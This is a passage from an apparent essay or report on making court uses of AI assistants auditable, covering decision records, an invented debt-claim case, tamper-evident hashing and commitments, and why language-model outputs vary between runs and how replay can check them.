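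A court could keep all these records and still use the assistant for the wrong job. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) therefore calls for evidence of how and why people created a system, linked to the records of what it did. If a court bought its assistant to sort files by urgency and clerks began asking it about time limits, that use could be improper even if every log was in order. Even a complete trail doesn't settle whether the use was proper, because somebody still has to judge whether the linked records justify the action. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) makes this point about software engineering, where standards define traceability by the links between items such as a requirement and its test.

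Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, narrows the unit to a single decision. A record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, derive it again (or see exactly why nobody can) and challenge it. Brandes argues that such a record must answer ten questions:

1. What did somebody assert, and who was it?
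2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. On what material did the decision rest?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Under which rule, and how did the decider apply it?
6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the result not establish?
8. What must stay true for the result to hold?
9. Can anyone derive the decision again, and which parts can nobody repeat?
10. On what grounds, and where, can somebody challenge it?

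Brandes argues for each of the ten questions by taking a record that answers only the other nine and asking which of the four uses would fail.

Cobbe and colleagues expect the reviewer to collect information from several stages, and leave the format open because different reviewers need different things. Brandes instead wants the decision to be understandable from one document, written when the decision is issued, because readers cannot tell an accurate later account from a rationalisation. Brandes has the better argument for appeals, since appeal judges work from the file and can't ask vendors for logs. But that document would not show that the court never tested its assistant on time limits, or that forty other cases share the same fault. A court therefore needs both a short record of each decision and the purchase and configuration records it cites.

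In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) proposes also recording the options a system considered and rejected. The proposal is for software agents that choose among services under a set of policies. In Chernov's test, all six audit questions could be answered from such a record and two from an ordinary log of approvals and refusals, though Chernov also chose the questions. For a legal assistant, the rejected options are the passages that the search found but did not pass to the model.

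### A debt claim that looks out of time

In this invented case, a borrower took out a loan in 2018, had to repay it by 14 January 2020 and did not. The law gives the lender six years to sue, and a part payment within that time restarts the six years. A later amendment shortened the period to four years, but only for loans made after 2023.

The lender sues on 3 March 2026, which is 48 days too late if nothing restarted the clock. In fact the borrower paid £200 on 2 June 2021, so the lender has until June 2027. But the lender's first account statement omits the payment, and the lender files a corrected one only on 20 April. By then a clerk has already asked the assistant whether the claim is out of time. Nobody asks again, and on 8 May the judge dismisses the claim. A detailed decision record might look like this:

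| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Case documents and versions | Claim form, filed 3 March 2026; loan agreement of 2018; account statement, version 1, filed 3 March |
| Instructions | The clerk's question, asking whether the claim is out of time and for the relevant dates; the vendor's standing instructions, version 12 |
| Model version | Exact identifiers of the language model and of the assistant software |
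| Settings | Sampling settings and random seed; limit of five passages; one run |
| Passages retrieved | Database edition of 1 April 2026; the six-year rule for older loans, the part-payment rule and three judgments; a list of the passages the search left out |
| Raw output | The claim is out of time because the six years ended on 14 January 2026. The account statement shows no part payment. If there was one, the period started again. |
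| Later edits | The clerk deleted the last two sentences on 7 April at 10:40 |
| Review | The clerk compared the dates with the claim form on 7 April; the judge read the memo on 6 May and did not open the account statement |
| Use in the decision | The order of 8 May adopts the memo's dates and conclusion |

A reviewer can now work out what went wrong. The assistant had the uncorrected statement, answered correctly on that basis and warned that a part payment would change the result. The clerk cut the warning. The corrected statement then lay in the file for 16 days before the judge read the memo.

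If the record omits the document versions, a reviewer finds only the corrected statement in the file. It then looks as if the model missed a payment that the statement clearly shows, and the court may abandon software that made no mistake. If the record omits the instructions, nobody can tell whether the clerk asked an open question or asked for reasons to dismiss the claim.

The model version matters less for explaining this memo than for checking for faults later. Without it, the court cannot tell whether the vendor has since reported a fault in that version, or find the other cases that may be affected.

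The recorded settings should include the number of runs, because otherwise nobody knows whether the clerk kept the first answer or the fifth. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) warns that a person can rerun a program that uses random choices until they get the result they want, and that a computer can try thousands of outcomes in minutes.

If the retrieved passages are missing, the reviewer cannot tell whether the model took the six years from the statute or reproduced them from its training. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that a court must apply the law in force when the events happened and check for transitional provisions. Suppose the search had returned only the new four-year rule. Based on the first account statement, the claim is late under either rule, so the conclusion would have been the same and the mistake easy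 to miss. Once the payment date is corrected, the rules give different results, because four years from the part payment ended in June 2025 and six years end in June 2027. A judge who corrected the date but kept the four-year rule would dismiss a valid claim a second time.

Linna and Linna also warn about the burden of proof, the rule on who loses when the evidence is too weak. An account statement that lists no payment doesn't prove that there was none. The list of passages would show whether the model's input included any rule on the burden of proof.

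If the raw output isn't kept, only the clerk's shortened memo remains, and the model appears to have left out the warning. Courts already face this problem with other kinds of evidence. According to *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026), a defendant in Bulgaria may contest the transcript of a secretly recorded conversation. The court must then obtain the original recording, let the parties listen to it and compare the two. The raw output likewise needs to be kept so that a memo edited by a clerk can be checked against it.

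If the court kept the output and the memo but no record of edits, a reviewer would see that two sentences had disappeared, but not who removed them or whether the corrected statement had arrived by then. Without the times of review, nobody could show that the judge read the memo after the lender filed the correction. If nothing connects the memo to the order, the judge can later say that the memo made no difference, as the trial judge said of the COMPAS score in Loomis.

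This record still has no fields for several of Brandes's questions: why the matter was not already settled, what the result does not establish, what must stay true for it to hold, whether anyone can derive the decision again, and how to challenge it. Leaving out what must stay true did the most harm here, because the memo's conclusion held only as long as no part payment came to light. If the clerk had entered that condition when closing the memo, anyone who registered the new account statement on 20 April could have seen that it reopened the question. The clerk could also have noted that a late claim does not prove the borrower owes nothing.

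A form with all the right fields does not guarantee useful answers. Brandes took three invented decision records and reduced each to the emptiest version that an automatic format check would accept. All 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were then blank. Real records have similar defects. EU law requires online platforms to submit a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict a user's content. Brandes drew 25 statements from 25 platforms. A language model graded them under fixed rules, and Brandes checked the grades. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the content fell under the rule. One had "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

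Although the sample is small and 23 of the statements came from a single day, it is enough to show that people will fill a compulsory field with anything the software accepts. Court software can capture most of the debt record automatically, but the clerk has to write the note of what was checked, and that field is the most likely to be filled with stock wording.

### Protecting the record from later changes

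Logs are ordinary files, and Kroll and colleagues point out that someone with access can rewrite them to show a sequence of events that never happened. Organisations usually respond by restricting access or by sending log entries to a separate machine. Both measures require trust in whoever runs the machine that holds the logs.

A hash is a short value that a public formula calculates from a file of any length, and it makes changes to the file detectable. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With the common formula SHA-256, the word "hello" gives a 64-character hash beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one, or to recover an unpredictable file from its hash.

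Suppose the court stores the hash of the account statement that the assistant received on 7 April. If somebody later replaces that statement with the corrected one, to make it look as if the model had overlooked the payment, the replacement won't match the stored hash.

That person might replace the stored hash as well. A chain makes this harder because each new hash also covers the one before it:

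h₁ = H(record 1)
h₂ = H(h₁ followed by record 2)
h₃ = H(h₂ followed by record 3)

H is the hash function. A change to record 1 changes h₁, and with it h₂, h₃ and every later value. Somebody who controls the whole chain can recalculate all these values, so the court has to give the latest one to people outside its control, for instance by printing it on every order it sends to the parties. Anyone who rewrote last month's records would then also have to change the printed orders in the lawyers' files to avoid detection.

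Courts can also cover a whole bundle of files with one value by building a Merkle tree, which means hashing the files, then hashing the hashes in pairs until a single root hash remains. *Better practices for audits* (Hammant, 2018), a software developer's blog post with later additions, describes a financial supervisor who writes down the root hash of a firm's evidence in pen and recomputes it from the preserved files seven years later. With a Merkle tree, somebody can also prove that one document belonged to the bundle by revealing only that document and a few hashes.

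### Checking a secret rule

A plain hash can give away a short secret. If a court published the hash of a risk score that runs from 1 to 6, anyone could hash the six possible numbers and see which one matched. A cryptographic commitment prevents this. In a simple version, the court adds a long random number r, the opening key, to the message m and publishes

c = H(r followed by m).

Without r, an outsider learns nothing useful from c. Once the court reveals r and m, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that m is the original message. Kroll and colleagues compare a commitment to a document in a sealed envelope, which outsiders cannot read and the author cannot change.

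One proposal uses three cryptographic commitments for each automated decision: A to the rule, B to the inputs in that case and C to the outcome. With a zero-knowledge proof, the decision-maker can then show that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed outcome, without revealing any of the three. If the same A appears in every case, the public can verify that one fixed rule applied to everyone. If the decision-maker published A before the first case, nobody adjusted the rule to suit a particular person. When somebody challenges an outcome, a court can order the decision-maker to open the commitments, and can compare their contents with what the decision-maker published.

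Northpointe could have published a commitment to the COMPAS formula and given Eric Loomis the opening keys for his own 21 answers and his scores. He could then have verified that the formula in use before his arrest produced those scores from those answers, which would have ruled out a fault in running it. Kroll and colleagues add that such proofs can also cover a property of the rule, such as using certain inputs only for certain purposes. A proof of this kind could have settled the dispute over how COMPAS used gender while keeping the formula secret.

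He would still not have known how much an earlier arrest raised his score, or whether the formula predicted anything. The vendor must also build the proofs into the software from the start. This seems manageable for a sum like a risk score, but Kroll and colleagues concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications, and a language model performs billions of calculations for every token. It takes little computation for a court to commit to the file that contains a model, but far more to prove that this model wrote a particular memo.

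### What a protected record cannot prove

Hashes and commitments preserve an entry whether or not it is true. One defendant's assessor wrongly counted a hearing the defendant had missed while in jail, and a proof would have confirmed the resulting incorrect score of 4.

Brandes demonstrates the same limit with an invented decision about how to label an item in a dataset. One version of the record lists a dissenting vote as agreement and the decision as unanimous. This version passes every automatic check and looks complete to a reader. Only comparing it with a log that the decider did not write could reveal that it is false. For a court, that log could be the vendor's log of the same session, so the contract should require the vendor to keep one.

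An intact record may also be incomplete. A chain of hashes shows that nobody removed an entry after the court deposited the latest value, but not that every event produced an entry. If a clerk asks a chatbot on a private phone, the court's chain stays consistent even though the query is missing from it. A hash also establishes only that a document existed by the time of the deposit, not when somebody wrote it.

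A decision-maker can also lose or destroy the opening key. An observer then knows that something is wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues point to a US rule that allows a court to presume that electronic evidence was unfavorable to a party that destroyed it on purpose. The rule is a useful threat against a vendor or a prosecutor, but it fits less well when the court itself has lost the record, because the court is not a party to the case. An appeal court would probably have to order a new hearing instead.

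Finally, a rule can apply equally to everyone and still be bad. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Kroll and colleagues also say that proving a procedure is consistent does not make the policy good. A sufficient record has the more limited use of helping someone who was not present find the mistake.

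### Cost, secrecy and the judge's deliberations

Storing the records costs little. If an assistant processes 100,000 tokens per question, at about four characters per token, each record takes up about 0.4 megabytes. A court that asked 10,000 such questions a year would need about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Record-keeping has more serious drawbacks, because it takes staff time and changes how people behave. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who work with algorithmic systems for *Accountability Capture*. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the change positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered information in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online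 recruitment platform, mostly had five years' experience or less, and worked in many sectors, so their answers may not carry over to courts.

It is best to let software record whatever it can and to keep written notes for decisions that matter. If a judge finds a precedent through a search and then reads it, the search needs little more than a line, but a risk score or a summary of evidence needs the full record. A deposited hash would also have exposed the bulk changes before the audit, if the organisation had hashed the original entries.

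Vendors object that records expose trade secrets, and lenders' suppliers say the same about credit scores. Much of the debt record contains no secrets. A version number, a list of case documents and the output reveal little to a competitor. The court can order the vendor to disclose its formula or standing instructions under seal, so that only named people may read them, or appoint a neutral expert to inspect them and report only the answer to a set question. Neither arrangement harms the vendor's legitimate interest in keeping its method from rivals. Because an expert's report leaves the affected person relying on someone else's reading, that person should be able to propose questions and respond to the report.

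Privacy is a stronger objection, because a decision record can contain medical reports, children's names and bank details. Chappidi and colleagues' respondents described barriers to automatic recording in their own words, and the most common was complying with the law on privacy and consent. A court can avoid making second copies by storing a reference and a hash for each document already in the case file. It can also limit who may open the record, log each access, and delete the contents once the time for appeals and reopening has passed. Cobbe and colleagues also recommend access controls.

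Another option is to keep a full record for the parties and publish a reduced one. Brandes found a drawback to this in the EU database. Platforms must tell the affected user how to contest a restriction, but the public version has no field for that information. A court that publishes a reduced record should decide which questions the public still needs answered, rather than simply delete whatever looks sensitive.

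The hardest objection to answer is that judges' deliberations are confidential. Judges need room to try out ideas and abandon them. A judge who asks an assistant for the best argument for dismissal may be testing a doubt, but the losing party would present the question as proof of bias. If every query could be disclosed on appeal, judges might stop using the court's tool and turn to private accounts, where no record exists. A log that the judge's superiors can read would threaten judicial independence more than it helped the parties, as the reports about China's FaXin system suggest.

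Much of the record can be disclosed without exposing the judge's deliberation. A risk score, like an expert's report, is material the judge received, and the parties should see it before the hearing. The names of the tool and the documents it processed reveal nothing about what the judge thought of them. In the debt case, a list of those names would have been enough to let the lender respond. If the lender had learned in April that the memo was based on version 1 of the account statement, it could have pointed to version 2 before the judge decided anything.

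The judge's questions and the drafts are a different kind of record, and a court can seal them. They would stay sealed unless a party gave a specific reason to suspect a procedural fault, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the file. A judge from another court or a neutral expert would then answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular sentence came from the tool or whether the reasoning existed before the citations. In the Quebec arbitration with invented authorities, an answer to the second question could have helped the court.

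Canadian law makes a similar distinction for tribunals. In Tremblay v. Quebec (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed questions about the internal procedure a social-benefits tribunal used to review its members' draft decisions. The questions did not concern the members' thinking about the case. The court held that secrecy remains the rule unless a party has valid reasons to believe the process was unfair. It also said that tribunals cannot claim as much secrecy as courts, so the ruling does not settle what a party may ask about a judge's use of AI.

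A party needs a reason to have a sealed record opened, but often the only evidence of a fault is inside it. The defendants in the Horizon cases were in much the same position. If somebody outside the judge's chain of command regularly checked a random sample of sealed records, they would catch some of the faults that no party could suspect. Judges may resist even these checks, and their cooperation would probably depend on who controls access to the records.

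## Can the system be run again to give the same output?

A fixed formula gives the same result every time it is run on the same inputs, so a Public Safety Assessment or a child-support calculation is easy to repeat. The court has to keep both the inputs and the version of the program originally used. If the maker has updated the tax tables since the child-support order, the current version may give a different amount even though nobody made a mistake.

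A party may also doubt that the program on the court's computer was built from the source code that an expert inspected. Software developers solve this with reproducible builds, which Hatta (2026) describes in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. Anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. The party's expert can then build the program independently and compare its hash with that of the court's copy.

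Even a fixed formula can be hard to rerun if it needs other people's data, as the Houston teachers found.

### Why a language model may answer differently

A language model's probabilities for the next token come from scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, which the user or the vendor sets. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, their probabilities at 0.5 are about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature falls, the software selects the more likely token more often. At a temperature of zero, it skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score.

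The randomness is deliberate. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that randomness makes text more varied and can improve reasoning, for example when a model solves a problem several times and the software takes the most common answer.

Changes to the configuration can also alter the answer. A vendor may replace a model without changing its name. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI warns users that outputs may change over time, and provides a "system fingerprint" to help them track these changes. A court can see from a new fingerprint that something has changed, but can't use it to restore the old configuration. Once a vendor retires a model, outsiders can't run it. A court can avoid both problems by using an open-weight model, one whose learned numbers the developer has published, and keeping a copy of the file.

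The documents that the assistant searches change too, but if the court has saved the retrieved passages, a technician can skip the search and give those passages directly to the model.

The memo may differ from one run to the next even if the passages are saved, the model is preserved and the temperature is set to zero, because of the way computers round numbers.

### How a rounding error can change a word

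Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010, because 1008 rounds to 1010

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example. Adding up eight numbers whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders, gave 102 different totals.

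Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The claim is" on a computer that rounds each sum to three significant digits. The score for "timely" is exactly 1000, and the score for "late" is the sum 1000 + 4 + 4. If the computer adds from the left, both words score 1000, and the software breaks the tie by taking whichever comes first in its vocabulary, say "timely". If the computer adds the two fours first, "late" scores 1010 and is chosen. The model then continues from the chosen word, so the next sentence will give reasons for whichever conclusion that word states.

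Real models round much more finely, but a single score depends on an enormous number of additions. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports such a switch. At the 280th step of an answer, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs, which reversed the order of two competing tokens. Those two values are adjacent in the 16-bit number format used, so a smaller change was impossible.

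The order of the additions varies because a server usually processes requests in batches, which is more efficient than running them one at a time. The chip splits long sums among its processing units, and the fastest way to split them depends on the batch size. A clerk's question may be batched with three other requests on Monday and thirty on Tuesday. The number and length of those requests can affect the rounding, but their content does not leak into the answer.

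A server's output for a request can depend on the other requests processed in the same batch. Engineers often attributed varying outputs to the chip's processing units, which may finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. The results differed when it processed a row of numbers alone and in a batch of 2,048. A server therefore gives the same output if it receives exactly the same requests in the same groups, which no single user can arrange. Qi and colleagues found an exception on Nvidia's H100 chip with its default software, where the text varied even when a request was alone in its batch, until they switched off one component.

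### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses shared the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are correct.

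In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal traffic. The two outputs for each request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first different token, most differed again almost immediately.

Some differences between runs have consequences. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to write an instruction to another program, and two of the instructions changed depending on which other requests were in the batch. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, compiled 500 questions from real cases, each with the facts, both sides' arguments and the question of who should win. Even at temperature zero, leading models sometimes named different winners when asked the same question again. Those models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5) are now old, and the questions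 were hard, so the study does not show how often a current court assistant would change its answer. But judges are most likely to want help with hard questions.

The token probabilities from a single run can show which words might change in a rerun. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how these probabilities shifted between runs on four models and several types of chip. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. A court could therefore save the probabilities along with the output. If "late" had a probability of 0.98, a rerun would almost certainly give the same word. If it had 0.51 against 0.49 for "timely", the memo might have reached the opposite conclusion on a busier day. Two words may also have similar probabilities earlier in the memo, in a sentence about dates, so a reviewer has to check the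 whole text.

### Why a fixed seed doesn't help

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same output, because the software takes the highest score and the scores can shift. A fixed seed does not guarantee it either, for a similar reason. The seed is a starting number from which the software calculates its "random" draws, so the same seed gives the same draws, but the probabilities can still shift. Suppose the software picks "late" whenever the draw is below that word's probability. A draw of 0.5995 gives "late" if the probability is 0.600, but a different word if rounding has lowered the probability to 0.599.

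Ordinary sampling software can also produce different draws for the same request when the batch changes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Each request gets its own seed, which a hash function turns into the random numbers. This makes random sampling repeatable as long as the scores are repeatable too.

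### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is batch-invariant computation, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The lab had to rewrite three kinds of calculation. The hardest was attention, in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, standard software might divide the work into four parts of 250, and into a different number when the batch changes. The new version cuts after every 256 tokens, which gives three parts of 256 and one of 232 however many other requests there are.

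With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. A thousand short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after an improvement, which is 62 percent longer than with standard software. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to about 34 percent, but recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

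Later measurements vary widely. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant versions of three common operations take 2.12 to 5.61 times as long as the standard ones. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular program, more than doubled the processing time. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant software for its latest model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the overhead in generating text is negligible. The overhead therefore seems to depend largely on how much engineering goes into the software.

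A court that asks a few dozen questions a day would hardly notice if each memo took twice as long. The vendor has more reason to object, because one customer's need for repeatable answers can slow down every other request in the batch. Gond and colleagues measured this with eleven simultaneous requests, for which standard software generated a total of 931 tokens per second. When one request needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to process all eleven in its deterministic mode, and the total fell to 415.

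Their own system, LLM-42 (January 2026), reached 911. It first generates a few dozen tokens the fast way, in whatever batch is convenient. It then recalculates them in a group of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order, and compares the two versions. Suppose the text begins "The", the fast version continues "claim was late", and the check gives "claim is". The system discards "was late" and continues from "The claim is". Users see only text that has passed the check. The system can reproduce that text, but the text is no more accurate than the fast version.

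Checking tokens in large groups takes less computation but wastes more work when a token fails. The system had to regenerate about 7 percent of the tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46 percent when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check small pieces of several requests together. With this method, the regenerated share stayed below 11 percent on all their workloads, even when every request needed a repeatable answer. A vendor can turn on the check for a court's requests without turning it on for other customers.

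BlockLock instead fixes the number of requests in a batch and the space reserved for each, so that the protected request always goes through the same calculation. This added only 5 to 7 percent to processing time on vLLM. Qi and colleagues have not yet tested it on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.

A vendor's "deterministic mode" may not be fully deterministic. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores that such modes gave for identical prompts. On one of Meta's Llama models, vLLM's batch-invariant mode gave matching scores in every test. On Google's Gemma3-4B, all four configurations of vLLM and SGLang tested gave some different scores. Scores differed when the batch changed, when the server split a long prompt into pieces, and when it reused calculations from an earlier request. The last two conditions are likely to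 occur often with a court's assistant, because case files are long and every request starts with the same standing instructions.

A different score does not always lead to a different word, so these modes may still be good enough. But the court should ask for a test on the model it uses. Qin and colleagues also built their own engine, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that the scores depend only on the request and the fixed set-up. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, though it runs more slowly than standard software.

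### One set of software and hardware

All these methods work only within a fixed set-up. Qin and colleagues exclude any change of number format, compiler or hardware from their guarantee, and Qi and colleagues exclude a move to a different generation of chips. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch* that splitting the same model across a different number of chips can also change its output at temperature zero.

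An appeal may come two years after the memo. By then the vendor will probably have installed new chips and updated its software several times, and an update that fixes a security hole may also change the order of some additions. If a court wants exact replay, its contract must require the vendor to keep a working copy of the old set-up until the time for appeals has passed. Alternatively, the court can run an open-weight model on its own machine and later disconnect it from the network so that it no longer needs updates. The finished model is enough for a replay, so the court does not have to repeat the training, which Hatta considers difficult though not impossible.

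### When nobody can reproduce the exact output

If the model is no longer available, a technician can still rerun the rest of the software using record-and-replay. This method requires a saved copy of every response from the model. The technician feeds these responses into the software and checks whether the final result is the same.

The method is particularly useful for agents, which are language models that work in several steps and call tools such as databases. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent two programming tasks 50 times each, with sampling randomness switched off. On one task, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck in repetitive loops, and the longest run produced more than seven times the average amount of text. An early difference in wording can lead to a different tool call, which gives the agent different information to work with.

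AgentReplay records the text that goes in and out of the model, the order of the steps and the time each tool takes. During a replay, the model still does its calculations, but the software replaces each token the model selects with the recorded one. The software waits as long as each tool took instead of calling it again, so a replay does not resend an email or, with some financial agents, repeat an order. Pan and colleagues designed the system to compare server speeds, but a court could use the same approach to check an assistant.

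In the invented debt case, a technician would feed in the saved response and check whether the assistant again displays all three of its sentences. If the warning about a part payment disappeared, the fault would be in the software that formats the memo, and the court would have been wrong to blame the clerk. However, this replay starts from the saved response, so it can't show that the model produced it.

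An expert who still has the model could test whether it wrote the recorded text, even without the original chips. The expert would run the text through the model and check the probability of each token. At temperature zero, each token should be the most likely one or very close to it. Rounding rarely makes a very unlikely token the most likely one, so a sentence full of improbable tokens would suggest that somebody edited the text or that a different model wrote it. The test might miss a small edit that uses likely tokens.

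Another option is to ask the question many times and report how often each answer comes up, as Judge Newsom did in the robbery case with ten runs of each chatbot. He did this because Claude gave a slightly different answer when he repeated his question, according to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*. The Decoder's *Ordinary chatbot answers could be an asset in court, judge suggests* reports that the answers consistently described physical restraint as force applied through direct contact or a device.

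Ten matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem. If a different answer has probability q on each run, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

In the Feynman test, 8 of 1,000 runs gave "New York City", so ten runs would miss that answer about 92 percent of the time. An answer given in 26 percent of runs would still have a 5 percent chance of not appearing in ten runs. With a hundred runs, the same 5 percent chance applies to an answer given in 3 percent of runs.

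The court should set the number of runs in advance, report all of them, and count the legal conclusions, since the wording will vary anyway. It should do this while the model is still available, ideally on the day it relies on the answer. If 97 of 100 runs produce the conclusion that the debt claim is late, the memo was at least typical of the system. If only 55 do, the judge received a nearly random result presented as a finding. Even the same conclusion in all 100 runs would not have helped the lender, because every run would have used the account statement that omitted the part payment.

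### Should courts insist on identical outputs?

Joshi and colleagues think developers should not make identical outputs their default goal. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible texts, so showing only one hides how uncertain the model is. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable when tested once on a standard prompt often failed when the wording changed, and rare but dangerous outputs appeared only when the researchers sampled many times. They would rather have a stable spread of answers, or answers with a stable meaning, than exactly the same text each time. They accept that exact repetition is very useful for debugging and some audits.

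Much of this is an argument against judging a model by a single answer at temperature zero. It is a weaker argument against making the model's arithmetic repeatable. With SGLang's seeded sampling, a court can measure the uncertainty by asking the same question with 100 different seeds and comparing the answers, and it can later reproduce any one of them.

The parties and the appeal court also have to know what was in the particular memo the judge read, and a spread of possible answers cannot show them that. If 97 of 100 reruns give the answer "late", this does not prove that the judge's memo gave the same answer or contained the warning about a part payment.

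Saving the raw output meets this need without any replay, and costs far less. Exact replay is useful when someone disputes the saved text, or when the text is lost but the inputs survive. A hash cannot show whether the text was genuine when the court stored it. If the preserved system reproduces the memo word for word from the recorded inputs, forgery is very unlikely. A different memo is a reason to suspect the record if the arithmetic is repeatable and the record is complete. With ordinary software, the mismatch may only reflect a difference in server load.

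One drawback of repeatable systems is that people can mistake consistency for reliability. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would be perfectly deterministic. In a court, a repeatable assistant would treat two borrowers with identical files the same way, which is fair in one respect, but it would also make the same mistake in both cases. On a close question, it would give every clerk the same answer without showing that the alternative was almost as probable. Before adopting such a system, a court should have it tested with many seeds and differently worded questions, and make the results available to the parties.

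## Does a replay, or the system's own explanation, show why it gave that output?

Suppose an expert has preserved everything from the invented debt case, reruns the assistant and gets the same memo word for word. This confirms that the system concludes the claim is late when given these documents and this question, but the match could have several causes. The assistant may have reasoned correctly from an account statement that omitted the part payment, in which case the software needs no repair. It may overlook part payments even when a statement lists them, in which case the court has to recheck every similar memo. Or the clerk's wording may have changed the answer, because the clerk asked whether the claim was out of time rather than whether it was still in time.

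An exact rerun can't separate these causes because it keeps all of them in place. A perfect match also doesn't show that the output was right, as with the risk score of 4, which relied on a wrongly counted hearing.

### Changing one thing and running it again

In a counterfactual replay, the expert restores the recorded state, changes one input or one step, runs the system again and compares the results. In the debt case, the expert could give the assistant the corrected account statement and leave everything else alone. Answers can vary between runs, so a single run of each version isn't enough. With 100 runs of each, the results might look like this:

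| What the expert changes | Runs that conclude "late" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97 |
| Nothing, second batch | 95 |
| Corrected account statement instead of the first one | 4 |
| "Is the claim still in time?" instead of "Is it out of time?" | 92 |

Correcting the statement removes more than 90 of the "late" answers. This shows that the conclusion depended on the missing payment and that the assistant takes part payments into account when it has them.

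The count is five lower with the new wording, but that gap is too small for the expert to tell the court that the wording mattered. It is too close to the noise floor, meaning the differences that appear when nothing has been changed. The two unchanged batches already differ by two, and chance alone would often make them differ by three or more. With 1,000 runs of each version, a real five-point effect would stand out.

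*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) sets a rule for this: use a "null replay", in which nothing changes, to measure how much the output varies by chance, and report no effect smaller than that. Without such a rule, a party could alter details of the file until one rerun came out differently, then claim that the alteration caused a difference that was due to chance. Even with the rule, somebody who tries fifty changes will probably find one whose effect exceeds the threshold by luck, so the court should have the expert list the changes in advance.

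The changed version must also be something the system could plausibly have received. If the expert deletes the account statement, the assistant may behave oddly because debt claims normally come with one. For the same reason, Mahale has the model choose again at a step in an agent's run instead of removing the step.

The noise floor can be high on real models. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, had three small open-weight models solve school mathematics problems and looked for tokens where the model had almost chosen a different one. Matteson substituted the alternative, let the model finish the solution several times with each token, and calculated

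effect of the token = share of correct answers with the original − share with the alternative.

Matteson then repeated the same requests with the same random seeds. Among tokens that had an effect in at least one pass, 9 to 23 percent of the estimates changed between positive, zero and negative. The rounding that makes ordinary reruns vary also caused these changes.

An auditor who arrives later has a harder task because the model's working memory from the original run is gone, and the auditor can only feed the saved text in again. In Matteson's main test, this raised the disagreement from 15 to 34 percent. Most of the changes were between some effect and no effect, and they roughly cancelled out over many tokens, so averages were fairly reliable. But a court usually wants to know about one memo. With batch-invariant software, all three passes gave the same result at all 395 tokens tested.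 This agreement is a better reason for a court to want repeatable arithmetic than being able to see the same text twice.

### Finding the step that mattered

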